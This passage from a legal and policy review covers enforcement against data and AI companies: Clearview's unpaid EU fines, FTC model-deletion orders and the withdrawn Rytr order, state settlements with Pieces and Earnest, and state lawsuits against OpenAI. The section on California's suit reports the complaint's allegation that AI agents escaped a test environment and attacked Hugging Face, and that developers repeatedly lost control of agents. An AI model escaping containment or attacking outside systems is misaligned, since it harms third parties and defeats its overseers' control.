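Clearview does not appear to have paid any of the fines. The four imposed in the EU total €90.5 million. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, the French and Greek ones were still unpaid, according to Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024).

The CNIL's October 2022 decision gave Clearview two months to stop collecting French residents' data without a legal basis and to delete what it had, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Privacy Laws & Business' *France's DPA fines Clearview AI €5.2 million* reports that Clearview sent no evidence that it had complied. In May 2023 the CNIL announced a further penalty of €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at the full rate, but this did not help it collect the original fine.

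To seize Clearview's money in New York, an authority would need help from American courts, which traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. Clearview's lawyer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable," the Associated Press reported in *Clearview AI fined $33.7 million by Dutch data protection watchdog* (Corder, 2024).

Clearview also has a strong reason not to comply, because complying could harm its business far more than ignoring the fines has. After the French fine, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is a French citizen, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. The GDPR protects people in the EU whatever their nationality, but their location is also hard to tell from a photograph. If Clearview cannot identify which photographs show people in France, it might have to delete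 far more of its database than the CNIL demanded. Clearview argues that a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

Some authorities and campaigners have therefore turned their attention to the people who run the company. Under Italian law, anyone who disobeys a ban like the Garante's faces three months to two years in prison. The Dutch authority said it was studying whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against the company and its managers. These threats matter most to executives who want to travel to Europe, and none is known to have led to a conviction.

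Authorities have had more success with Clearview's customers, which have offices and budgets in Europe. The Swedish and Finnish authorities opened cases against their own police forces rather than the company. The Dutch authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that Clearview's violations made "using the services of Clearview illegal," as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Clearview said it had closed its European trial accounts after receiving complaints through European authorities.

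The GDPR has kept Clearview out of the European market, but Europeans are still in its database. The Italian authority put the collection at more than 10 billion images in February 2022. The French authority put it at more than 20 billion that October, and the Dutch authority at more than 30 billion by May 2024.

### DeepSeek and the app stores

The Chinese company DeepSeek presented European authorities with a similar problem in January 2025, when its chatbot suddenly became popular. On 28 January the Garante asked which personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante barred it from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

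DeepSeek's legal position was much weaker than Clearview's because it offered its chatbot directly to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied without regulators having to show monitoring. Like Clearview, DeepSeek had no EU establishment, so other authorities began their own inquiries. In February 2025 the EDPB extended its ChatGPT taskforce to the enforcement of data protection law on AI generally. The dozen or so inquiries were still separate in June 2026, though on the Court of Rome's reasoning a real EU office would bring them under one lead authority.

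Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried a different method. Kamp asked DeepSeek to meet the GDPR's conditions for sending users' data to China or withdraw its apps from German stores. When it did neither, Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google in June 2025 as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove them.

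This method is suited to regulating a company that wants European users and reaches them through stores with offices in the EU. It would do little against Clearview, which needs only photographs and can collect them from New York.

None of the authorities has made Clearview stop scraping, but their decisions are better precedents than those from many larger cases. The authorities agreed on what the law required of Clearview. The French decision is public, carefully reasoned and on the merits, and its reasoning applies to anyone who builds a face database from the web. The Dutch fine became final because Clearview never objected to it. A lawyer could rely on either decision to advise a European start-up that such a product is unlawful.

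## FTC cases on AI and the withdrawal of the Rytr order

The European authorities ordered Clearview to delete the data it had taken. In the United States, the FTC has gone further in several cases, ordering companies to delete software they built with people's data. It developed this remedy in an uncontested case and then in settlements, and it used more settlements to apply Section 5 to facial recognition and AI writing tools. It cancelled one of these, the settlement with Rytr, 53 weeks after making it final.

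### Deleting the model as well as the data

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, obtained Facebook data through an app that offered users a personality survey. In July 2019 the FTC accused the firm of collecting users' Facebook IDs after promising that the app would not download their names or other identifying information. The firm had gone bankrupt and never answered the complaint. That November the commissioners issued an opinion finding that it had broken the law, and ordered it to destroy the data and any algorithms or equations that came even partly from it.

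Unlike consent orders, the Cambridge Analytica decision includes a reasoned opinion on the merits. But nobody argued the other side, and the firm was bankrupt and had little left to delete.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they switched the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not switch it off until April 2019. The company used faces from their photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. This was ordinary deception, as in the GeoCities case. But the final order of May 2021 required Everalbum to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the data (quoted in Villafranco and deLorimier, 2025). Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, welcomed this as a change of course, because the FTC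 had let Google and Facebook keep such technology in earlier settlements.

In March 2022 the FTC obtained the same remedy under the children's privacy law. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for users as young as eight, and the government alleged that it collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

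Deletion became more important to the FTC after the April 2021 *AMG Capital* ruling made it much harder to obtain money for a first violation of Section 5. If a company deletes its data but keeps the model it trained on them, it retains most of what it gained. An order to delete is also more specific than an order to act reasonably, so it should be less vulnerable to the vagueness objection that defeated the FTC in *LabMD*.

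In a critique for the Washington Legal Foundation, Villafranco and deLorimier object to the words "in whole or in part" in the FTC's orders. A company without good records may be unable to trace every model that used the data, and the FTC could demand years later that it delete a product that made only slight use of the data. These problems would be serious for the developer of a general-purpose model, who might have to scrap a very expensive product because a small fraction of its training data was unlawful. They were not serious for Everalbum, which had assembled particular sets of faces to train particular models. The FTC has not had to defend such an order in court, since Cambridge Analytica never appeared and the other two companies settled.

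### Rite Aid and careless facial recognition

In July 2020 Reuters reported that the drugstore chain Rite Aid had installed facial recognition cameras in hundreds of stores. The FTC brought its case in December 2023. It alleged that from 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid had used the cameras to look for people whom staff had earlier suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the system matched a shopper to a stored picture, it alerted employees, who followed people around the store, told them to leave, called the police or accused them in front of friends and family.

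According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one of them. Over five days, it matched a single stored picture to shoppers more than 900 times, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle.

The FTC charged that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition was unfair. It alleged that shoppers suffered humiliation, searches and false accusations, and that they could not avoid the cameras because the company did not tell them about the system. It also alleged that any benefit in preventing theft did not justify running the system without safeguards. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and made it delete the pictures and the models derived from them. It also set conditions for using similar systems after the ban, and these conditions closely matched the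 alleged failures.

| What the FTC alleged | What Rite Aid would have to do |
|---|---|
| It did not test the system's accuracy before using it | Test before use and regularly afterwards |
| It stored blurry pictures from security cameras and phones | Set standards for image quality |
| It gave staff little training on false matches | Train staff on the system's limits |
| It did not track errors, though false matches were likelier in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas | Monitor for errors and bias, and stop using the system if it cannot control the risks |
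| It did not tell shoppers about the cameras | Post notices, tell people when it adds them to the database, and answer complaints |

The Rite Aid order gives other retailers far better guidance than the BJ's Wholesale order, which did not name a single security measure. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who approved the case, said other companies should treat it as a baseline. But the legal theory behind it has the usual weakness of a settlement, because Rite Aid, which was in bankruptcy at the time, did not contest it, and no judge decided whether careless use of facial recognition is unfair. The order no longer has much practical effect on Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in October 2025.

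### Operation AI Comply

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Four of them concerned claims about AI. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer," and the FTC alleged that it had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The other three were against sellers of business opportunities who had promised customers easy income from AI-powered online stores. All five commissioners, Democrats and Republicans, voted for these four cases.

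The fifth case concerned Rytr, which sells subscribers a writing assistant. One of the assistant's many functions was to write a detailed customer review from a few words and a tone chosen by the user. According to the FTC, the reviews contained specific, often material details that the user had not entered, so they would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. One user had generated more than 83,000 reviews (DLA Piper, 2025).

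The FTC accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive the public, not of making false claims itself. Under an old doctrine known as "means and instrumentalities," that also violates Section 5. The FTC also charged Rytr with unfairness, alleging that its tool would flood the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* quotes the complaint's phrase, "no or de minimis legitimate use." Rytr agreed that for twenty years it would not sell any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

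Three Democrats voted for the settlement, and two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson objected that the theory would apply equally to makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards, since someone could use any of them to write a false advertisement. The comparison is not quite fair, because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, could make up details about a product the user had never tried. But the dissenters had found a real gap in the complaint, which did not allege that anyone had ever posted one of the reviews. The outgoing majority made the order final on December 16, 2024, again over both dissents.

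### Why the FTC set the order aside

A month later Donald Trump became president and made Ferguson chairman. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation." On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only remaining commissioners, both voted to do so. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the cancellation the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

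The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons, one about the law and one about policy. The legal reason is that the facts in the complaint, even if true, did not violate Section 5. The commissioners identified three situations in which a supplier can be liable for someone else's deception:

- it gives sellers deceptive marketing material to use on their customers;
- it sells a product that is deceptive by its nature;
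- it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law.

Rytr had not written any marketing material for its customers to pass on. Its tool was not inherently deceptive either, since an honest customer could use it to draft a review and then correct the draft. The complaint mentioned users who had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that these users were using the reviews to deceive anyone.

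The knowledge point is the closest call of the three. It is hard to think of many honest reasons for one customer to need 83,000 reviews, and "reason to know" requires less than actual knowledge. But the FTC's evidence on this point had a gap, which a complaint tracing the reviews to shopping websites might have closed. The decision therefore does not protect every AI writing tool. On the commissioners' account of the law, a competitor could still be liable if it has records of customers posting invented reviews. The FTC can also pursue the people who post them, under a rule on consumer reviews that it issued in 2024. DLA Piper describes warning letters that the FTC sent to businesses under that rule.

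The commissioners rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint did not show that the tool had caused substantial injury or was likely to. They also thought the complaint ignored the benefits of a tool that helps people write. In LabMD, earlier commissioners were more willing to infer likely harm and did not require proof that anyone had misused the leaked file.

The commissioners' policy reason was that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. They derived this largely from the legal reason, since an order that corrects no violation protects nobody and any burden it imposes is therefore undue. They did not estimate the burden, which for Rytr was the loss of one feature among many. They were concerned about the example the order set, and they quoted Ferguson's warning about strangling "a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle." The decision thus leaves open whether the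 FTC would cancel an order that rests on a sound legal theory but heavily burdens an AI company. Canceling an order on that basis would endanger far more orders, including those that require companies to delete models.

### A correction or a change of majority

People who see the reversal as a correction have good evidence. The objections began the day the FTC announced the case, and the commissioners who prevailed in 2025 made the same legal argument that Ferguson and Holyoak had made in dissent. No court had tested the theory in this form. The agency also kept the cases that had a stronger legal basis, and it cited its DoNotPay order with approval in the document that cancelled the Rytr order.

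The only relevant things that had changed since 2024 were the people in charge and the White House's instructions. Congress had not amended Section 5, no court had reinterpreted it, and the commissioners cited no new facts about Rytr. Advertising Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* (2025) accepts that one can argue for the reversal in good faith, but warns that companies can now rely less on earlier settlements.

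The FTC chose to cancel this order because the theory behind it was weak, and it could do so because the majority had changed. A court ruling that the theory was weak would have been a safer source of law, because later commissioners could not have overruled it. Without one, a future majority could use the same theory against another company.

The procedure for withdrawing the order did little to test the decision. The 2024 settlement had at least gone out for public comment. In 2025 Rytr consented to the withdrawal and waived its right to notice, so the commissioners could act at once. They noted that reopening an order on their own initiative requires no stronger showing of public interest than issuing it did. Rytr had no reason to appeal, so the withdrawal has the same defect as the settlement, in that no opponent argued against it before a judge.

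A company that asks the FTC to change its order has a much harder task, because it must show a significant change in the law or facts, or a clear public interest, and support this with detailed evidence. Villafranco and deLorimier found that only three companies under consumer protection orders from the agency's own tribunal had asked for changes since 1995. The FTC granted the retailer Sears's request in full, granted part of the nutrition chain GNC's, and suggested that AOL withdraw its request.

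Available accounts describe 2025 as an unusual year for reopened FTC orders, but nobody has published a reliable total. The Advertising Law Updates article reports that more orders were reopened in 2025 than in any earlier year but does not give the number. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts only final orders that the agency cancelled on its own initiative, and finds just one or two others in two decades.

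The FTC also cancelled at least two merger settlements that year. In July, its three Republicans cancelled the settlements over Exxon's purchase of Pioneer and Chevron's purchase of Hess (Kowarski, 2025, *Exxon-Pioneer, Chevron-Hess settlements fully vacated by US FTC*). They called both "untethered from any cognizable legal theory." The Chevron order was only six months old.

But the new majority has also refused to reopen some orders, including one involving the energy companies EQT and Quantum. In the second week of December 2025, it rejected a petition from Scott Zuckerman, whose company sold SpyFone, a "stalkerware" app that let people secretly monitor someone else's phone (Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer, *FTC Updates (December 8-12, 2025)*, 2025). Zuckerman had asked the FTC to cancel or change a 2021 order that bans him from the surveillance business. Ferguson and Meador turned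 him down less than two weeks before they released Rytr from its order. In 2026 X asked the FTC to end its 2022 privacy order, arguing that it has since built a new data protection program, and the FTC invited public comments (LexBlog). X's petition is a better test of the majority's willingness to reopen orders than Rytr's case, because X's order came from a more conventional charge. The FTC had accused the company, then called Twitter, of using phone numbers it collected for security to target advertising.

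The form of an order also affects how easily a new majority can undo it. The FTC issued the Rytr order itself and could cancel it by a vote. Judges entered the Rite Aid and WW orders, so the FTC would have to persuade a court to lift them. A new majority may want to lift the Rite Aid order, because no Republican sat on the Commission when it approved the case. But the FTC alleged in that case that shoppers had actually been harmed, and the commissioners found no such allegation in the Rytr complaint.

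### The AI cases the FTC still brings

Skadden sees a "dual approach" in the cases since Ferguson took over: the FTC has largely stopped suing companies over what their AI products can do, but still sues them for misrepresenting it. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* names protecting minors as the other main priority, and says the agency now pays less attention to discrimination by automated systems and to the use of personal data for training. If so, the theories behind Rite Aid and Everalbum are dormant, though the FTC has not repudiated them.

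| Company | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| accessiBe | Its AI tool did not make websites comply with accessibility guidelines, as it had claimed | $1 million settlement, April 2025 |
| Click Profit | It falsely claimed to use advanced AI, among other deceptions | Judgments of over $20 million, August 2025 |
| Workado | It overstated the accuracy of its detector of AI-written text | Consent order without payment, August 2025 |
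| Air AI | Its "conversational AI" failed at basic tasks such as making calls | Lawsuit filed in August 2025 |
| Disney | It labeled children's videos on YouTube as not made for children, which led to the collection of their data without parental consent | $10 million penalty, September 2025 |
| Apitor | It let a Chinese analytics company collect children's locations through its app | $500,000 penalty, suspended because it could not pay |
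| Sendit | It collected data from under-13s without parental consent and sent users fabricated messages | Lawsuit filed in September 2025 |

The FTC's cases over exaggerated claims about AI are the easiest to make legally, like its early cases over privacy policies. They are therefore likely to stand, but they add little to the law. A developer that describes its product accurately learns nothing from them about which uses of AI are unfair.

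The Disney, Apitor and Sendit cases are not about AI, but the children's privacy law behind them also applies to chatbots and lets the FTC seek penalties for a first violation. In April 2025 the agency published changes to its rule under that law and explained that companies need separate parental consent before they disclose children's data to others for training AI. The FTC thus answered by rule, in advance and for all companies, a question it had approached in the Kurbo case by punishing one company. In September it also demanded information from seven companies about how AI companions affect children and teenagers, which may lead to cases.

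Ferguson would not describe any of this as making doctrine. He told CNBC in March 2025, "I'm a cop on the beat," and said he did not think it was the FTC's job to be a regulator. His 2026 position on AI is hard to reconcile with that view.

### The 2026 statement on accuracy

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the FTC to explain when its power to police deception overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful outputs. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* gives the deadline as March 11, 2026. The FTC published only a draft, on July 1, more than three months late.

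Under the draft's theory, people expect a chatbot to pursue the goals they give it, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers the chatbot's answers toward some other goal, such as an ideological one. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that such steering may be deceptive even if the company does it to comply with a state law, and names Colorado's AI Act as an example. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers could be at risk.

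The first part of this theory is a plausible extension of old cases. In Eli Lilly, the FTC treated a mild statement about privacy as an implied promise to take care, and a company that sells its chatbot as accurate makes a much stronger promise. The claim about state law is weaker. Section 5 does not expressly override state laws, so the FTC argues that they must give way where they conflict with it, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. Yet the FTC concedes in the draft that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about what its model is meant to do. If so, the company can obey both the state and the FTC.

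The International Center for Law & Economics, which had earlier criticized the FTC's data security settlements, commented that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both. It also said the draft was too vague to provide the explanation the executive order had called for.

Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would not be binding. To enforce its theory, the agency would have to bring a case against a developer and defend it in court, where it would face questions about free speech as well as deception. The draft is awkward for Ferguson because it proposes a new theory of liability, and he had objected in Rytr to a new theory that threatened a young industry. This time, however, the FTC asked for comments before bringing a case.

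### The president's power over the commissioners

Congress designed the FTC to change slowly. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, no more than three may belong to the same party, and the president could remove a commissioner only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and Slaughter sued.

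On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). It held that the limit on removing FTC commissioners is unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the agency "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control it (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

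The dismissals of Slaughter and Bedoya may have decided what happened to the Rytr order. Both had voted for the settlement, and Holyoak's resignation in November 2025 left two Republicans on the commission. If Slaughter and Bedoya had still held their seats that December and voted the same way, the vote to cancel the order would have tied 2–2, and the order would have survived at least until the Senate confirmed another Republican.

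A new president used to wait for seats to fall vacant, but can now replace every commissioner at once, subject to the Senate's approval of the successors. Companies therefore have more reason to look at the vote when deciding how much weight to give an FTC settlement. Republicans and Democrats both approved the case against DoNotPay, and the agency still cites it. A settlement that only one party supported is a poorer guide to what the FTC will enforce after the next election. A future majority that favored the Rytr theory would need to file a new complaint and then reach another settlement or go to trial, because it could not restore the old order.

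## State attorneys general and the first AI settlements in the United States

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and is elected in most states. Nearly all can sue companies under a state consumer protection statute that bans deceptive and often unfair practices in much the same words as Section 5. Unlike the FTC, many can seek a penalty for a first violation. Texas and Massachusetts direct their courts to be guided by the FTC's readings of Section 5, so FTC doctrine, and perhaps a reversal like the one over Rytr, can pass into state law. But attorneys general do not need the FTC's permission to sue, and several have pursued AI companies over conduct that the agency now mostly leaves alone.

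### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a generative AI tool that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals supplied it with patient data in real time. Hallucinations are false or misleading outputs, and Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, notes that Pieces also claimed a critical hallucination rate below 0.001 percent, which is the same number.

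Texas alleged ordinary deception under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Attorney General Ken Paxton said in a press release that his investigation had found deceptive claims about the product's accuracy and safety (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2024). In the agreement, however, the state alleged only that the claims were "likely inaccurate" and "may have violated" the Act, and Pieces denied any violation.

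Pieces objected publicly to the announcement, as Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reported. The company pointed out that the agreement did not mention safety, covered only how the company reported hallucination rates, and required no payment. A hospital executive or rival developer who read only the press release would have thought Texas had proved much more than it had.

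The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that the company files with a district court for approval under the *Voluntary Compliance* section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code. It is not an admission, but a later breach is initial evidence that the company broke the Act. Pieces's assurance expires after five years, but the state can cancel it after one year if the company asks.

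The settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what any accuracy figure in its advertising means and how it calculated the figure. Pieces must also make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the tool. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) turns these terms into questions other businesses could ask before buying an AI product.

That is a sensible use of the document, because the duty to define a metric suits any company that advertises one. But Texas did not publish its own estimate of the error rate or explain why it doubted the company's. Pieces had devised its own scale for the severity of errors and said the industry had no common one. Without one, the state would have had trouble proving at trial that the company's figure was false. Developers therefore learn that they should show their method, but not which methods are good enough.

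### Earnest and automated loan decisions

The July 2025 Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, a private student lender, is far more detailed. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* is 22 pages long and describes how Earnest decided who could borrow and at what price. Statistical models scored each applicant, and staff could overrule the models.

| What the state alleged | What Earnest must do |
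|---|---|
| Until 2018 staff could overrule the model, with no written policy on exceptions | Train staff, review their decisions every year and keep records for four years |
| Until September 2017 the refinancing model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college | Keep that rate, and the college's rank, out of every model |
| Until June 2023 Earnest automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card | Drop the rule and not build it into any new model |
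| Rejection letters gave wrong reasons, because staff had to choose from an incomplete menu | Use interpretable models and check that each reason is accurate |
| Earnest did not test its models for unequal results | Test them every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint |

Earnest, which denied every allegation, also agreed to pay $2.5 million, set up a team to oversee its algorithms, and send the state a compliance report followed by annual reports for three years.

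Massachusetts had no AI statute, so Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell used Chapter 93A, the state's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, together with the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The federal law forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give specific reasons for a rejection, and Campbell treated a breach of it as a breach of Chapter 93A. She alleged, for example, that the college default rate, a seemingly neutral measure, penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Such a disparate impact claim does not require proof that the lender meant to discriminate.

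Campbell also alleged that failing to test a model could by itself be unfair or deceptive. Earnest had advertised its underwriting technology, and she reasoned that customers would expect it to have adequate safeguards against discrimination. The FTC had found a similar implied promise in Eli Lilly's mild statements about privacy. The argument matters most for models that learn from past decisions, because a lender that uses one without testing it can repeat old biases without noticing. According to the state, Earnest designed one of its models partly to replicate an earlier system's decisions, including arbitrary ones.

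Metrey (2025), in the law firm article *No AI Law?*, called the settlement a "roadmap" for governing automated lending. Another lender could copy its list of tests, records and reports almost line by line, but would still not know what result counts as failing a test. The assurance gives no figures for the gap between groups, sets no threshold and prescribes no testing method. It also does not discuss whether the default rate helped to predict repayment, which a lender would argue at trial. It bans the use of college rank as well, but explains an unequal effect only for the default rate.

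In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest case as state action after that retreat. Federal law may stop covering disparate impact in lending, in which case Massachusetts would have to rely on its unfairness claim alone, and no court has tested that claim.

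### State AI laws at the end of 2026

States have also begun to pass laws written for AI. Only some of them apply yet.

| Law | Main content | In force from | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Bans systems built for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm | January 1, 2026 | Attorney general, after giving 60 days to fix the problem |
| California SB 53 | The largest developers of the most advanced models must publish safety frameworks and follow them; smaller developers of such models must also report serious incidents | January 1, 2026 | Attorney general |
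| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties for developers of advanced models | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice and explanation when automated systems influence important decisions about people | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general |

California, New York and Illinois all built their laws for advanced models around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The rules on automated decisions differ more. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) compares Colorado's law with regulations under California's privacy law that take effect on the same day. California covers a system only if it substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado also covers one that guides or assists a decision and has more than a trivial influence on the outcome. If software ranks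 job applicants and a recruiter with real authority reviews the whole file before choosing, Colorado would probably regulate the software and California would not.

Colorado also shows how easily a rule can change before anyone enforces it. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024 that never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it in April 2026, which put enforcement on hold, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. In May, legislators replaced the act with a narrower one. The attorney general's office then drafted detailed rules and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding and includes no examples. The objection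 is fair, since the office could have written the policy into the rules. The Chamber also asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first duties.

Federal efforts to override these laws have had little legal effect so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The executive order of December 2025 also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a law that overrides the states. The moratorium would have spared laws that apply to all businesses, such as general consumer protection statutes. Settlements like those with Pieces and Earnest are therefore less exposed to a federal override than the new AI laws are.

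No attorney general appears to have brought a public case under the Texas act or SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, and Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported the company's denial.

### Three lawsuits against OpenAI

When states did sue OpenAI in 2026, they relied mainly on older law.

| | Florida | Texas | California |
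|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | June 2026 | October 23, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Defendants | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI |
| Main legal basis | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Deceptive trade practices | Unfair competition, public nuisance |
| Main concern | Harm to ChatGPT's users | Marketing ChatGPT as safe | Testing experimental models without adequate safeguards |
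| What the state wants | Penalties, and no data collection from under-13s without parental consent | Up to $10,000 per violation, no access for minors, outside approval of new models | Penalties and court orders to end the danger |

The California case concerns a cyberattack in July 2026. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control. According to the complaint, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident.

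Part of this is the theory the FTC used against Microsoft in 2002, that a company deceives people if it promises security it does not have. Public nuisance goes further. It covers conduct that endangers the public, including people who never read a promise or used the product, so it suits an attack on a third party's computers.

The complaint's caption cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes. SB 53 also seems to fit, since it requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks and the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies. One likely reason for its absence is that SB 53 provides for fines, whereas the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests. SB 53 could still enter the case through the unfair competition law, which also covers business practices that break another statute.

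California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued about three months after announcing the investigation, but a ruling on the merits could be years away.

In its suit against OpenAI, Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve the company's new models before release (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). A company that releases one model nationwide would find it hard to follow such an order in Texas alone, so a state judge could in effect control releases across the country. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

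Texas also reads its deception statute broadly. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that in the state's view a false statement can break the law even if no consumer saw it, relied on it or suffered harm. That goes further than the FTC's deception test, which considers how a reasonable consumer would take the statement.

Politics may influence which companies Texas sues. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, noted that Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT. Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, while California had opened an investigation. The claims against OpenAI may still be right, but the possible political motive makes it harder for other companies to tell whether Texas's choice of cases reflects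 a view of the law.

### Where the states agree and how they act together

Attorneys general of both parties agree that a company must not make false claims about its AI's accuracy or safety. They disagree most about discrimination. In the same month as the Earnest settlement, Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* described a demand for documents from Missouri's attorney general, who wanted to know why chatbots had ranked President Trump unfavorably when asked about antisemitism. Massachusetts was requiring a company to adjust its models to avoid unequal results, while Missouri was treating a chatbot's supposed slant as possible deception. A developer that adjusts its model to satisfy one state could prompt an investigation by the other.

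Joint investigations reduce such conflicts. Usually a few states lead, question the company and negotiate one set of terms for everyone. Each participating state then files those terms in its own courts under its own statute, so dozens of different laws produce nearly identical duties. Forty states did this with Google in November 2022, when it agreed to pay $391.5 million and give users clearer information about location tracking. But no state has to join, and no body like the EDPB settles disagreements. A state with a strong case has a financial reason to stay out. Texas pursued Google separately over location tracking and other practices, and settled in 2025 for $1.375 billion.

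The states do not appear to have reached a joint settlement over AI yet, though they have made joint demands. After the Hugging Face attack, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to Lena Park, writing for the news site Forkast. The group did not go on to bring a joint case. Two of its members sued OpenAI separately, Florida before the demand and Texas after it.

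A larger, bipartisan group formed in November 2026, when the bankrupt chatbot company Character.AI planned to auction its platform. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the sale would include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected that buyers would not be bound by any safeguards for the people in those chats. In early December the company announced a winning bidder, subject to court approval, and promised not to transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. The objections probably helped secure that promise, but it does not settle whether selling the adults' chats is lawful.

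### Lawyers and expertise

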